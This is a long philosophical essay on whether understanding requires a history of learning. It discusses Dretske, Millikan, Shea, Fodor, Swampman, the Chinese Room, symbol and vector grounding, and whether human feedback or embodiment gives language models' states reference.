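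Lockery and Stich compared this account with what biologists knew about *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. When experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, the slug's response to that neuron grew stronger, while its response to an unpaired neuron did not. Learning strengthened an existing connection rather than creating a new one. Lockery and Stich think this makes no difference to Dretske's account, as long as what the neuron indicates explains why its connection was the one strengthened.

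An innate reflex can look just like a learned response. Some moths dive when they hear a bat. A state of the moth's nervous system indicates the bat and causes the dive. Dretske denied that this state gives the moth a reason to dive, because the moth's genes connected it to the muscles before the moth ever heard a bat. What the state indicates in this moth did not help create that connection. Natural selection explains why moths with such wiring are common, but in Dretske's view it does not explain why this moth has it.

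Dretske's earlier view, in *Machines and the Mental* (1985), was stricter. He compared a police dog trained to find marijuana with its handler. Beckermann quotes the main passages in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989). When they smell marijuana, the dog and the handler are both in an internal state that means marijuana is present. The dog wags its tail because it is in that state, whereas the handler acts because of what the state means. Dretske concluded that machines, like the dog, respond to signs but never to their meaning. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he added that symbols are information only if they are relevant to whatever manipulates them, and that a computer's symbols are not relevant to the computer.

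If the rat passes this test, the police dog should too. Trainers teach police dogs by reward, so what the dog's state indicates explains its wiring, as it does for the rat. A machine whose connections came from feedback would then pass as well, though whether this includes language models is a separate question. The 1988 account counts only against machines that got their connections from a programmer.

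### Does the account work?

Beckermann doubts that a sign's meaning ever causes anything, even in people. A dog called Hasso has learned that a bell means there is food in the kitchen. His owner then decides to ring it only when it is raining. The bell now means that it is raining, but Hasso will still run to the kitchen at the next ring. He acts on the meaning he connects with the bell, and Beckermann says the same of people. Dretske could answer that the bell's old connection with food shaped Hasso's brain, and that nothing the owner does later can change this.

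Beckermann also notes that Hasso has not learned one fixed response. If Hasso is already in the kitchen, he may only turn round. If someone has shut the door, he may jump out of a window and come back in through the garden, and if he isn't hungry he may go on dozing. This suggests that Hasso has learned a fact about the kitchen, and Beckermann sees no obstacle in principle to a machine doing the same. The machine would need a state that normally occurs exactly when a certain condition holds and that guides its behaviour suitably. It would also have to learn to enter that state when it perceives the sign, because bells and words are arbitrary signs, but Beckermann's account does not require it to have learned to see a food bowl.

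Ludwig (1993) argues in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that beliefs affect behavior too flexibly for Dretske's account to explain. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, return the insult or plot your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. According to Ludwig, conditioning connects a state to only one type of movement, so the history of that connection cannot explain the other things the state causes. Dretske might reply that learning lets the state combine flexibly with many others, but Ludwig doubts that simple rewards could do this. Neural networks weaken this doubt, since training routinely produces states that contribute to many different outputs.

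Ludwig's other main objection is that C acquires its meaning too late to explain the rat's behavior. By the time C has the function of indicating the light, it already causes the rat to press the lever, so the function cannot have given C that power. C's earlier connection with the light did. Dretske could say instead that having indicated something in the past is enough for representing it, but then almost everything represents something, because anything that lasts for a while has indicated something. The objection seems sound, but it weakens step 5 more than step 4. Learning might still give C its meaning, even if that meaning does not explain what the rat does.

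Lockery and Stich attack step 4. Monarch butterflies taste foul because of a substance they store from milkweed. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the substance. A bird that has eaten several monarchs avoids both. Dretske's reasoning suggests that the state behind this avoidance represents foul-tasting monarchs, since the bird learned by eating them. But by the same reasoning, a rat that gets food on only some flashes of the light would represent only the rewarded flashes, which makes it hard to explain why it keeps pressing at the others. If the state instead represents whatever triggers it, it covers viceroys too and can never be wrong. Lockery and Stich conclude that the account fits only the crudest sort of belief. They still think that history helps explain behaviour, because we cannot learn from a diagram of a bird's neurons why it avoids viceroys and its neighbour does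 not.

Ludwig also appeals to the intuition that if we found out a person had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still feel comfortable explaining his actions by his reasons. The case is close to Swampman, but Ludwig reaches the opposite verdict, so it will not persuade anyone who already agrees with Davidson.

### Histories without learning

Even if meaning depends on history, it need not be a history of learning. Ruth Millikan described a chance double in 1984, three years before Davidson, and she too denied that it would have beliefs or hopes, on the grounds that it would have the wrong evolutionary history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce, and Millikan explains the functions of mental states in a similar way. She argues in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that because Swampman has no ancestors, nothing determines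 whether he uses his brain correctly, and thinking is no more its function than making good soup for cannibals.

If evolution can supply functions, an animal can have meaningful states that it never learned. A honeybee's dance tells other bees where to find nectar. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) notes that the dance has its evolutionary function regardless of the feedback bees get from collecting nectar. Millikan still gives learning a role. She says that a man needs the right personal history as well as the right ancestry for his thought to be about his wife.

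Shea accepts more kinds of history than Dretske or Millikan does. On his account, a system has a function if it reliably produces some outcome from a range of starting points and one of three processes has stabilised that outcome: natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the system's own survival. He adds intentional design, but only as a derivative case, because a designed function depends on what the designer had in mind.

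He illustrates survival with a small machine on wheels. It moves along a line, and one of its registers, r, tracks its position. Another register, t, holds a target. The machine computes the difference

δ = t − r

and drives its wheels accordingly. If t is 10 and the machine is at position 4, then δ is 6 and it rolls forward. At position 13, δ is −3 and it rolls back. It stops at 10, where there happens to be a power source.

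Suppose that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws an identical machine together by chance, and that a stray event then changes its target from 10 to 7. Shea thinks that nothing about the machine settles whether it has gone wrong or succeeded at a new task. But if the machine has already been running for a while and recharging at 10, it is still running, and still tends to go to 10, partly because it went there before, so stopping at 7 would now be a failure.

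He grants that this is so far an argument from intuition, then gives a reason for it. A system's internal workings explain how it reaches a goal, and its history explains why it has workings suited to that goal. He argues that it is useful to talk of correct and incorrect representation where both explanations are available. He therefore accepts that a system with no history has "no contents at the moment of creation", but only for that moment. Two monkeys could spring from a swamp, one disposed to grasp grapes and the other to grasp 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither would be making a mistake. Before long, grasping grapes would have helped keep the first monkey alive, while reaching to the right would not have helped the second.

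Shea's account counts against the constitutive claim, because his machine can acquire a function without changing any of its settings. It only has to keep using them and stay in working order as a result. If he is right, use can give a state meaning without any learning. But he limits his theory to fairly simple states and sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness, so someone could still hold that beliefs need more than use.

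Some who think that selection fixes meaning answer the Swampman objection by saying that their theory is about real creatures and Swampman is fictional. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that real creatures raise the same problem. At some point a random mutation must have given an animal the first inner state that tracked something useful, such as the presence of a predator. Her offspring inherited the state and behaved just as she did. If meaning requires a history of selection, the offspring's state had a meaning but hers did not. On Shea's account, her state would lack meaning for a much shorter time, because it would have a function as soon as it had helped her to survive.

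### Could present dispositions be enough?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the opposite view. He thought it obvious that Swampman believes that water is wet and, if Davidson believes it is Wednesday, that Swampman does too. Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but it would in situations close to his actual one. Fodor wrote that "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". In his view, past encounters matter only for thoughts of the form "that one there".

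Millikan replies that dispositions cannot do this unless someone specifies which situations count. Swampman would recognise Davidson's wife in good light, but he might not if she wore a clever disguise, and he might greet a stranger from Australia who looked just like her. He would take a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland for a real one. Millikan thinks we cannot solve this problem by counting only normal conditions, because we can say what is normal for Davidson only by looking at how his abilities developed, and Swampman's never developed.

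Jackman proposes a compromise in which we interpret people by weighing both how they have used a word and how they are disposed to use it, and past use usually takes priority when the two conflict. Swampman has no past use to override his dispositions, so we can take him to mean water by "water" from the start. Names are harder. A Swampman who appeared 20,000 years ago on an empty planet might have thoughts about toasters, since anything that does a toaster's job is a toaster, but not about the city of Memphis. Jackman's compromise fits the cases better than either extreme, though it does not answer Millikan's question about which dispositions to count. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that neither Fodor's proposal nor Dretske's succeeds, and that Dretske's appeal to learning does not explain how misrepresentation is possible.

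### Four identical networks

Imagine four small robots of the same make in the same building. Each has a camera and a neural network that steers it to a charging point marked by a red light. Inside the network is a unit that becomes active when the charger is in view, and its activity turns the wheels that way. The four networks have exactly the same weights, but they got them differently:

- **Trained:** the network started with random weights and adjusted them by trial and error, with a reward each time the robot recharged.
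- **Copied:** someone copied the trained network's weights into a new robot.
- **Designed:** an engineer who had never seen the trained network worked out every weight and typed it in.
- **Chance:** a faulty memory chip filled itself with the same numbers.

This would almost never happen by chance. With 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the probability of a match is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸¹⁶. The fourth robot, like Swampman, is meant to separate a system's history from its present workings.

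The table shows whether the unit's activity is about the charger according to each account, at the point when the trained robot has finished training and the other three have just been switched on.

| | Trained | Copied | Designed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Only if it has also dealt with people | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Dretske | Yes | Unclear | Only for the designer | No |
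| Millikan | Yes, if its way of learning has a function | Yes, if someone copied it because it worked | Yes, through the designer's purpose | No |
| Shea | Yes, from feedback | Yes, at least through the copier's purpose | Yes, through the designer's purpose | Not until it has recharged |
| Fodor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kuczynski | If it thinks at all, about this charger | If it thinks at all, about chargers in general | As for the copy | As for the copy |

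The constitutive claim is true only if the trained network's states have meaning and those of the designed and chance networks do not. Only Dretske's account clearly gives that result. Davidson requires more than the trained robot has, while Millikan and Shea accept histories that involve no learning by the robot. Beckermann's requirements for a perceptual belief do not mention the past, so they seem to treat all four cases alike, as Fodor's do.

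### Does a copy inherit its original's history?

The doubtful entry in Dretske's row matters a lot in practice because people routinely copy networks. A developer saves the weights to a file during training and loads them again later, and a company may run one model on thousands of machines. If copies do not inherit a history, a network that understood something would stop understanding it when someone switched off the computer and loaded the file into another one, which is very hard to believe.

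Dretske's principles can be used to argue for either answer. His "xerox principle" is that a perfect copy loses no information about the original, so the copied weights carry whatever information the trained weights carried about red lights and chargers. But carrying information is not the same as having the function of carrying it, and his reason for excluding innate reflexes seems to exclude the copy too. Its unit turns the wheels because someone loaded a file before this robot had seen any charger. Still, the copy has a better claim to meaning than the moth. Dretske thought that selection explains only why a certain wiring is common, whereas the original's training explains why the copy's weights have their exact values.

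The case for the copy is even stronger on accounts based on selection. Peters quotes a definition on which a trait has a function if its past effects helped things with that trait to reproduce. When someone copies a network because it finds chargers, that effect has helped the network to reproduce. If reproduction were the only kind of selection, the copy would have a function and the trained original would not, much as a new trait would have a function in the first mutant's offspring but not in the mutant herself.

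It seems best, then, to say that a copy inherits meaning from the original's learning. But this creates a problem for the constitutive claim. The engineer who typed in the third network had to learn about red lights and chargers, and its numbers depend on that learning, just as the copy's numbers depend on the original's. If learning anywhere in a network's ancestry is enough, hand-written knowledge qualifies, which the claim was supposed to rule out. If the learning has to take place in the network now in use, the claim rules out most of the AI systems that people use, since they are copies.

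A defender can argue that the cases differ because the copy's values came from feedback on what the trained weights did, whereas the engineer worked from general beliefs about chargers. The difference is real, but it comes in degrees. An engineer who tries fifty drafts on a robot and keeps the one that recharges most often is also using results to choose the weights.

### Can the verdict matter if behaviour stays the same?

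Even if we decide that the trained robot's unit is about the charger and the chance robot's is not, the two robots will do the same things in the same circumstances. Millikan raises the worry that such disputes are merely verbal. She recalls William James's story about campers who argued over whether one of them had gone round a squirrel that always kept to the far side of a tree. Once we know how the camper and the squirrel moved, the only question left is how to use the words "go round".

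She thinks the dispute about Swampman has more substance. A science needs what she calls a real kind, a group whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that we can learn about the rest by studying a few. Humans are such a group because they share ancestry, and Swampman does not belong to it. But she allows that Swampman and Davidson belong to another real kind, at least briefly, because their insides are the same. The four networks also form a real kind by that standard, so an engineer who had tested the trained robot in fifty rooms would have no reason to repeat the tests on the other three.

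Dretske and the philosopher Michael Tye hold that conscious experience consists in having states with the right sort of content. Peters thinks this view faces a serious problem if content also depends on past selection. The first animal with such a state would not be conscious, but her offspring would be, even though they behaved in exactly the same way. Consciousness would then seem to make no difference to what animals do, which Peters finds unacceptable.

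History can matter in other ways. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys the same goods as a real one, but its origin still makes it a forgery. History may also determine what counts as a mistake. If the trained robot drives up to a red bicycle lamp, it has made an error that its owner might want to correct. If the chance robot does so on its first outing, it has made no error, and anyone who wanted to repair it would first have to decide what it was for.

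These seem to be better reasons to care about what a state means than to deny that a system understands. When we say that people understand something, we are usually conveying what they can explain, predict or correct, and the four robots are equal in these respects. The chance robot might not lack meaning for long, since on Shea's account its unit begins to acquire a function once recharging has kept the robot running. Someone who insists that the robot understood less before then would have to say what we would get wrong about it by ignoring the difference.

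## Can text stand in for contact with the world?

The trained robot with the camera could see its charger and drive up to it. A language model in its first stage of training has only text. It processes sentences about chargers, rain and uranium without encountering any of them, and critics have long argued that nothing inside such a system can be about those things.

### The room inside the robot

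The usual starting point is the Chinese Room. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a book of rules. However good his answers are, the Chinese writing is "just so many meaningless squiggles" to him. He concludes that a computer does not understand Chinese merely by running a program, since the computer has nothing that he lacks in the room.

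Some critics replied that the trouble with the room is its isolation from the world. If engineers put the computer inside a robot that could perceive and move about, its symbols would have causal relations with the things they stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives Searle's answer, which is to put the room inside the robot as well. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He still matches symbols that mean nothing to him by rule, including those from the camera.

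Searle is right that a camera delivers unlabeled numbers, but the optic nerve also delivers unlabeled electrical impulses. If his answer worked against a camera, it would seem to work against an eye. Searle thought brains have causal powers that a program lacks, but the robot example does not show what those powers are.

His argument also does little to support the view that a machine must learn in order to understand. The rulebook could include rules for rewriting the rulebook whenever a reply goes badly. The man could follow these too and still not understand Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle aimed his criticism at neural networks as well as at systems with hand-written rules. If his argument is sound, no amount of learning will give a computer understanding, and if it is unsound, it doesn't show that understanding requires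 learning. Thórisson and Kremelberg agree with Searle about the room but think that a machine could do better by testing its own knowledge, so they need their own explanation of what the room lacks.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He called this the **symbol grounding problem**. It is narrower than the question of what understanding is, which he set aside.

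If you tried to learn Chinese as your first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, you would look up one string of characters and find only other strings. However many you looked up, you would never get from the words to anything they stand for. An English dictionary that defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big" has the same problem on a small scale.

The links between words may not be enough to show a learner what the words refer to. For example, north is opposite south, east is opposite west, and each direction has another next to it clockwise. If we replace each word with the next one clockwise, so that "north" becomes "east", "east" becomes "south" and so on, all of these statements remain true, so a learner cannot use them to work out which way is north. Adding "the sun rises in the east" helps someone who knows what the sun is, but a learner who has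 only words gets another link between words. A larger network of words allows fewer such rearrangements, so a great deal of text may reveal much more about the world than a short list does. Still, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally consistent, and that something else has to pick out the one that fits our world.

Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to the senses through two kinds of representation. *Iconic* representations copy the pattern that an object makes on the system's sensors. *Categorical* representations keep only the features that members of a category share, such as those that distinguish horses from cows. Once some symbols name categories that the system can recognise, it can combine those symbols to define others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the description "a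 horse with stripes". Under Harnad's proposal, a system therefore doesn't need first-hand experience of everything, as long as its definitions eventually lead back to categories it can recognise.

He expected neural networks to be good at finding such categories. But a programmer who somehow wrote a reliable horse detector by hand would also have connected the word "horse" to sensory categories. His proposal therefore requires contact with the world, and learning is only the most likely way to get the detector.

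### The octopus

Thirty years later, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the same worry about language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns in the signals. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself.

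Bender and Koller thought the octopus would mean nothing by its messages. They took meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a system that learns from words alone cannot learn what they mean.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away if asked how to build a catapult for coconuts. It would have no suitable answer because it has never come across a coconut. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, which weakens this part of the argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story with an octopus so good that the castaways may never notice the switch. This version is harder to refute, but it also has less support, because there is no longer a failed answer to suggest that something is missing. We have only the intuition that the octopus's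 words are empty, and Block's example of stored conversations has already shown that success in conversation cannot settle the matter either way.

### Five things called grounding

Language models turn each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and calculate with those vectors. This is not quite how Harnad pictured machines handling symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version of his question the **vector grounding problem**: how could lists of numbers be about anything beyond other numbers, without people to interpret them?

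They think that the debate has run together five kinds of grounding, which tie a word such as "dog" to different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it ties "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own images of dogs, or movements such as stroking one |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes the word to mean |
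| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs. An image, a neighbouring word, another speaker's concept and a database entry are all representations themselves, so we still need to explain how each came to be about dogs. Words such as "and" may be an exception, since their meaning is arguably just their role in inference. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

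This dismisses Harnad's proposal rather quickly. If a camera takes a picture of a dog, the image is connected with the dog as well as with a word. Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider this stronger sort of sensorimotor grounding, in which sensors have direct contact with the world, and still hold that reference doesn't require it. So the disagreement is over whether the system itself must have contact with dogs or whether other people's contact is enough.

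### What human feedback could add

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected because it carries that information. The second condition gives the state a function of the kind Dretske and Shea describe, so the state can fail at that function and be wrong.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think their first condition is easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but our thoughts are still about uranium. A defender of Harnad can answer that people who read about uranium already know metal, weight and danger at first hand, and can build on that knowledge. In a post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language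 model's complete dependence on human go-betweens is a substantial difference. But their first condition requires only information about the world, which can pass through go-betweens.

The second condition is harder, because the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, and success at this depends on what people wrote. The argument from human feedback runs as follows:

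1. People compare pairs of answers from the model and mark the better one, partly for its accuracy.
2. Further training makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so.
3. Internal states that help the model give accurate answers persist through this training, because they carry information about the world.
4. Those states now have the function of carrying that information. When they lead to a false answer, they have failed to do their job.

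Suppose that 70% of the sentences in the training text that identify Australia's capital give Sydney and 30% give Canberra. A perfect predictor of that text would give Sydney a probability of 70%, and a model that always answered "Canberra" would be a worse predictor. If judges who prefer true answers scored the models instead, the model that always answered "Canberra" would do better, because success would depend on which city is the capital rather than which city people usually name. A model could make mistakes and still have the function of giving true answers, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

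The obvious objection is that the judges reward what they believe. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney", so perhaps the model's states have the function of matching opinions. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that a human still judges success. The objection has some force, but a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes can still teach geography, and the judges' opinions are useful for training a truthful model only because they usually match the facts. The argument is strongest when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, as when developers reward a model for writing code that passes its tests. But the states selected by that training would be about software, which is only a small part of the world.

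Kryszak also points out that engineers select the internal states of a simple feedback controller, such as one that might keep an oven at a set temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. If the two conditions are enough for reference, the controller seems to qualify. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they deny that reference brings understanding. They say that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them.

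That reply protects their account of reference but makes it less useful for deciding whether a model understands. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding, and whether the models could be just as successful without it. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod made the related objection that it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training determined whether a model's output means anything, when that stage is not what makes the models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether an output is meaningful is a separate matter from how impressive it is.

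I may be able to explain why a bicycle stops when its chain comes off without being able to say what gives my thoughts their content. If a model learns the same dependencies by predicting text, it has most of whatever understanding it has before human feedback begins. That feedback might then determine what the model's states are about but add very little to its understanding of bicycles.

### Can predicting text do it alone?

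The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), concludes in its abstract that language models can meet both conditions "even without multimodality or embodiment", that is, without images or a body. This conclusion covers models that have had human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue "more tentatively" that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in areas with strict formal rules, such as board games.

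One argument that text can stand in for contact with the world is that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Take a room with a door that is open or shut and a lamp that is on or off. The room has only four states, but people could write thousands of stories about it. What can sensibly come next in a story depends on which state the room is in. A network that keeps track of the door and the lamp can therefore predict new stories with far less storage than one that memorises old ones, so training favours keeping track. Researchers have found internal states that track the board in networks trained on records of board games.

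Such states may not have the function of tracking the board, because training rewards a network for matching the record even where the record is wrong. If a careless scorekeeper always wrote down the wrong square for a certain move, the network would do best by learning the scorekeeper's habit. This hardly matters in a game with strict rules and good records, but it matters a great deal in ordinary text. People write fiction, tell lies and repeat one another's mistakes, so Coelho Mollo and Millière are right to be cautious here.

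Their account also has strange consequences for networks with identical weights. They agree with Shea that the states of a network that got its weights by chance would at first be about nothing. They imagine a network that learns only to predict text but by luck ends up with the same weights as a model that also had human feedback. Any states that got their meaning from the feedback in one model would be meaningless in the other, even though both would answer every question the same way. It is hard to see how one could understand more than the other.

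Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that meaning requires a history of learning, but that history may consist entirely of text and people's reactions to text. Their requirement doesn't imply that the learner must have had its own contact with the things it learned about.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

There is a shorter way to connect a model's words with the world. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to whatever it was first given to, through a chain of speakers who each learned it from someone else. Many people's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind found them first. When these people say "Peano", they are still referring to Peano and are wrong about him, even though Dedekind is the one who fits their belief.

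If reference doesn't depend on what a speaker knows or has seen, a language model may be able to borrow it. Rhee describes two versions of this idea. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words in a model's training data already have a history of use, so the data are more than bare strings of letters. Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output can inherit their reference from the training text, much as a student's use of "Napoleon" inherits it from a teacher's.

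This seems plausible, but reference of this kind doesn't require understanding. A child who overhears the word "quark" and asks what a quark is has asked about quarks without knowing anything about them. The word "Napoleon" on the tape in Block's machine also came from a programmer who was referring to Napoleon, so a chain of speakers can lead to a system that plainly doesn't understand. The machine doesn't have to learn anything either, since a programmer who types "Paris is the capital of France" into a database also passes on the name. Anyone who thinks hand-written knowledge is inadequate therefore needs a reason other than a failure to refer.

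In Kripke's account, each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person it came from. It is not obvious that a language model intends anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* builds an objection on this:

1. The same words can express different things on different occasions. "I'll meet you at the bank" may be about a river or about money, and what the speaker intends decides which.
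2. Language models lack the intentions and other attitudes that this requires.
3. So what they produce has no meaning.

The paper supports the second step by appealing to the vector grounding problem, arguing that a model trained only on text has no information about the things its words stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute this claim. If text does carry such information, the second step needs other support. There might be some, because a model can have a state that is about rivers without intending to talk about rivers.

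Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns speaking more than understanding. A mechanic who works out why a chain keeps slipping understands something about bicycles, even if she never intends to tell anyone. A model without communicative intentions may be unable to mean anything by a sentence, but it could still understand how the parts of a bicycle depend on one another.

### How a city becomes a set of numbers

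Rhee accepts that reference can pass from speaker to speaker, but thinks this account leaves out how a model uses what it inherits. The model has to take "Paris" to mean the city in France in one context and the one in Texas in another. A person who can refer to Paris can tell these places apart, connect the Louvre with the right one and accept a correction. Rhee calls this organised set of uses a *referential profile*.

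A much simplified model shows how numbers could do part of this work. Suppose that it can continue a sentence in only two ways, with "France" or "Texas", and represents each by a vector:

France = (1, 0)  Texas = (0, 1)

The model also turns the sentence so far into a vector, h. It scores each continuation by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

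p(France) = e^(score for France) / (e^(score for France) + e^(score for Texas))

After "Paris is the capital of", h might be (2, 0). "France" then scores 2 and "Texas" scores 0, so the probability of "France" is e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. After "Paris is a small city in", h might be (0, 2), which gives "Texas" the same 88% probability. Real models use thousands of numbers in each vector and many layers of calculation to compute h. Training sets the weights so that each context produces the right h. This is possible because people who knew the difference between the two cities wrote about them differently. Rhee claims that people's dealings with the world shape their language, and that training turns the resulting relations between words into stable relations between numbers.

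This comes closer to understanding than a bare chain of speakers does, because keeping the two cities apart and drawing the right inferences about each requires some grasp of how things are related. Yet Rhee denies that the models understand, and allows them at most a derivative kind of reference, because they have no perception, memory of events or intentions. This is in some tension with Rhee's argument that we can't inspect the private images in other people's minds, so we judge whether they refer to Paris by how they use the word, answer questions and respond to correction. Language models do well on many of these tests. The fact that their profiles come from other people's words can't be enough to discount this, because most of what anyone knows about Napoleon comes from the same source.

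### Is a body needed?

The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* includes a thought experiment about how much a richer record than text would help. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and feels, along with every movement the person makes. Millions of people wear one from birth, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have far richer sensory connections than any language model, but it would learn only from recordings and would never have done anything itself. They regard the sensory connections as a major difference from a language model, but deny that these would by themselves make the network's states refer to anything. They consider the recordings' additional information about the world a difference of degree.

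The example helps show what was right in Searle's answer to the robot reply. If a system only predicts data, a camera just gives it more data to predict. Adding a body does not automatically change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so in their view the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about. But when developers train a single network on images, instructions and movements, and adjust it so that the robot achieves its goals, some of the network's states persist because they help it change the world in the intended way. The critics who wanted to put Searle's computer in a robot would have done better to emphasise this feedback than the camera.

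Feedback doesn't have to come through a physical body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction is possible without grounding, since language models do it, but that the other three require it. An agent must be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and it discovers causes by acting and seeing what changes. To illustrate how an agent could do this without a body, they imagine a language model with tools and a memory that sets out to earn money on the internet. It sells small programs, compares how much each method earns, and puts more effort into whatever works. A human helper passes the tests that websites use to keep machines out, but contributes no ideas.

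The example makes a good case that first-hand experience can be digital, since the agent acts and finds out whether a program runs or a payment arrives. But Ma and Narayanan cannot use their definition to show that understanding requires learning, because the definition already makes learning from experience part of intelligence. They also say that acting in the world and getting feedback solves the Chinese Room problem, but they don't answer Searle's version with the man inside a robot, which was meant to show that it doesn't. And their agent has contact with files and payments, not with cups or coconuts. They reply that an intelligent agent doesn't need physical intuition if it doesn't deal with physical things. That may be true of intelligence in general, but it doesn't settle whether the agent understands cups.

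*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed case for starting with the physical world. Its example is a robot given the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". The robot needs to know where the cup is, how to hold it and what happens if it falls. Many current robots get much of their knowledge from a language model, and their developers add vision and movement afterwards. People develop in the opposite order. A child handles things, and breaks some of them, before learning the word "fragile", so the child already has experience to connect with the word.

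Pezzulo and colleagues add that abstract thought seems to reuse brain circuits that first served movement. When a rat explores an enclosure, certain cells in and around its hippocampus become active at particular places. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while the pitch of a sound changed, and had to let go when the pitch reached a target. Some of the same cells became active at particular pitches, as if the rat were moving along a line of sounds. In people, researchers have found similar patterns of activity when the "space" consists of fictional characters who differ in competence and popularity.

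This is good evidence about how animals acquire world models, but it can't rule out other ways of acquiring one. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which features of living things are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and they allow that passive and active learning might produce similar representations of some things, such as space. Their evidence also suggests that contact with the world doesn't have to supply everything. Some of the brain's navigation system is already organised before an animal starts exploring, and action then brings it into line with the surroundings.

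These three 2026 papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use "grounding" to mean different things. Rhee means a connection inherited through language, Ma and Narayanan mean a reliable tie between symbols and whatever environment an agent acts in, and Pezzulo and colleagues mean a world model formed through an animal's own continuous activity. The word "fragile" illustrates their remaining disagreement. A model that has learned only from text can associate the word with many others, such as glass, padding and apologies. If it also works as an agent on the internet, it may know firsthand that some programs break easily, but it has still never handled a physical object such as a cup.

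Pezzulo and colleagues think the order of learning matters, but it is not clear that it does. Someone who has read about snow for years and then walks in it doesn't have to learn the word again, and can connect what they read with the cold and the crunch underfoot. A robot that begins with a language model and then learns to handle cups might do the same, if handling them changes the states it already uses for the word "fragile".

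## Is there anything that only first-hand experience can teach?

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a learner with the best possible recorded experience. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision and learns every physical fact about it, including which wavelengths of light reach the eye from the sky and how they lead someone to say "the sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees colours. When Jackson published the example in 1982, it seemed obvious to him that she would learn something.

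The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* sets out his argument in three steps:

1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. There is some information about human colour vision that she does not have.
3. So not all information is physical.

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He later gave up the argument, and his *Postscript on Qualia* denies that Mary learns anything new about how things are. But one can be a physicalist and still think that Mary had to see red to know what seeing it is like. In a survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, 82% of respondents said that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. The psychologist Knut Nordby, who specialised in colour vision and could not see colours at all, was a little like Mary in real life.

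Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argued that Mary lacks an ability, not a fact. On his view, knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Someone given every measurement of a stranger's face might know more about the face than the stranger's mother does, and still fail to pick it out in a crowd. The mother can recognise it at a glance, but that need not mean she knows a fact about it that the other person doesn't.

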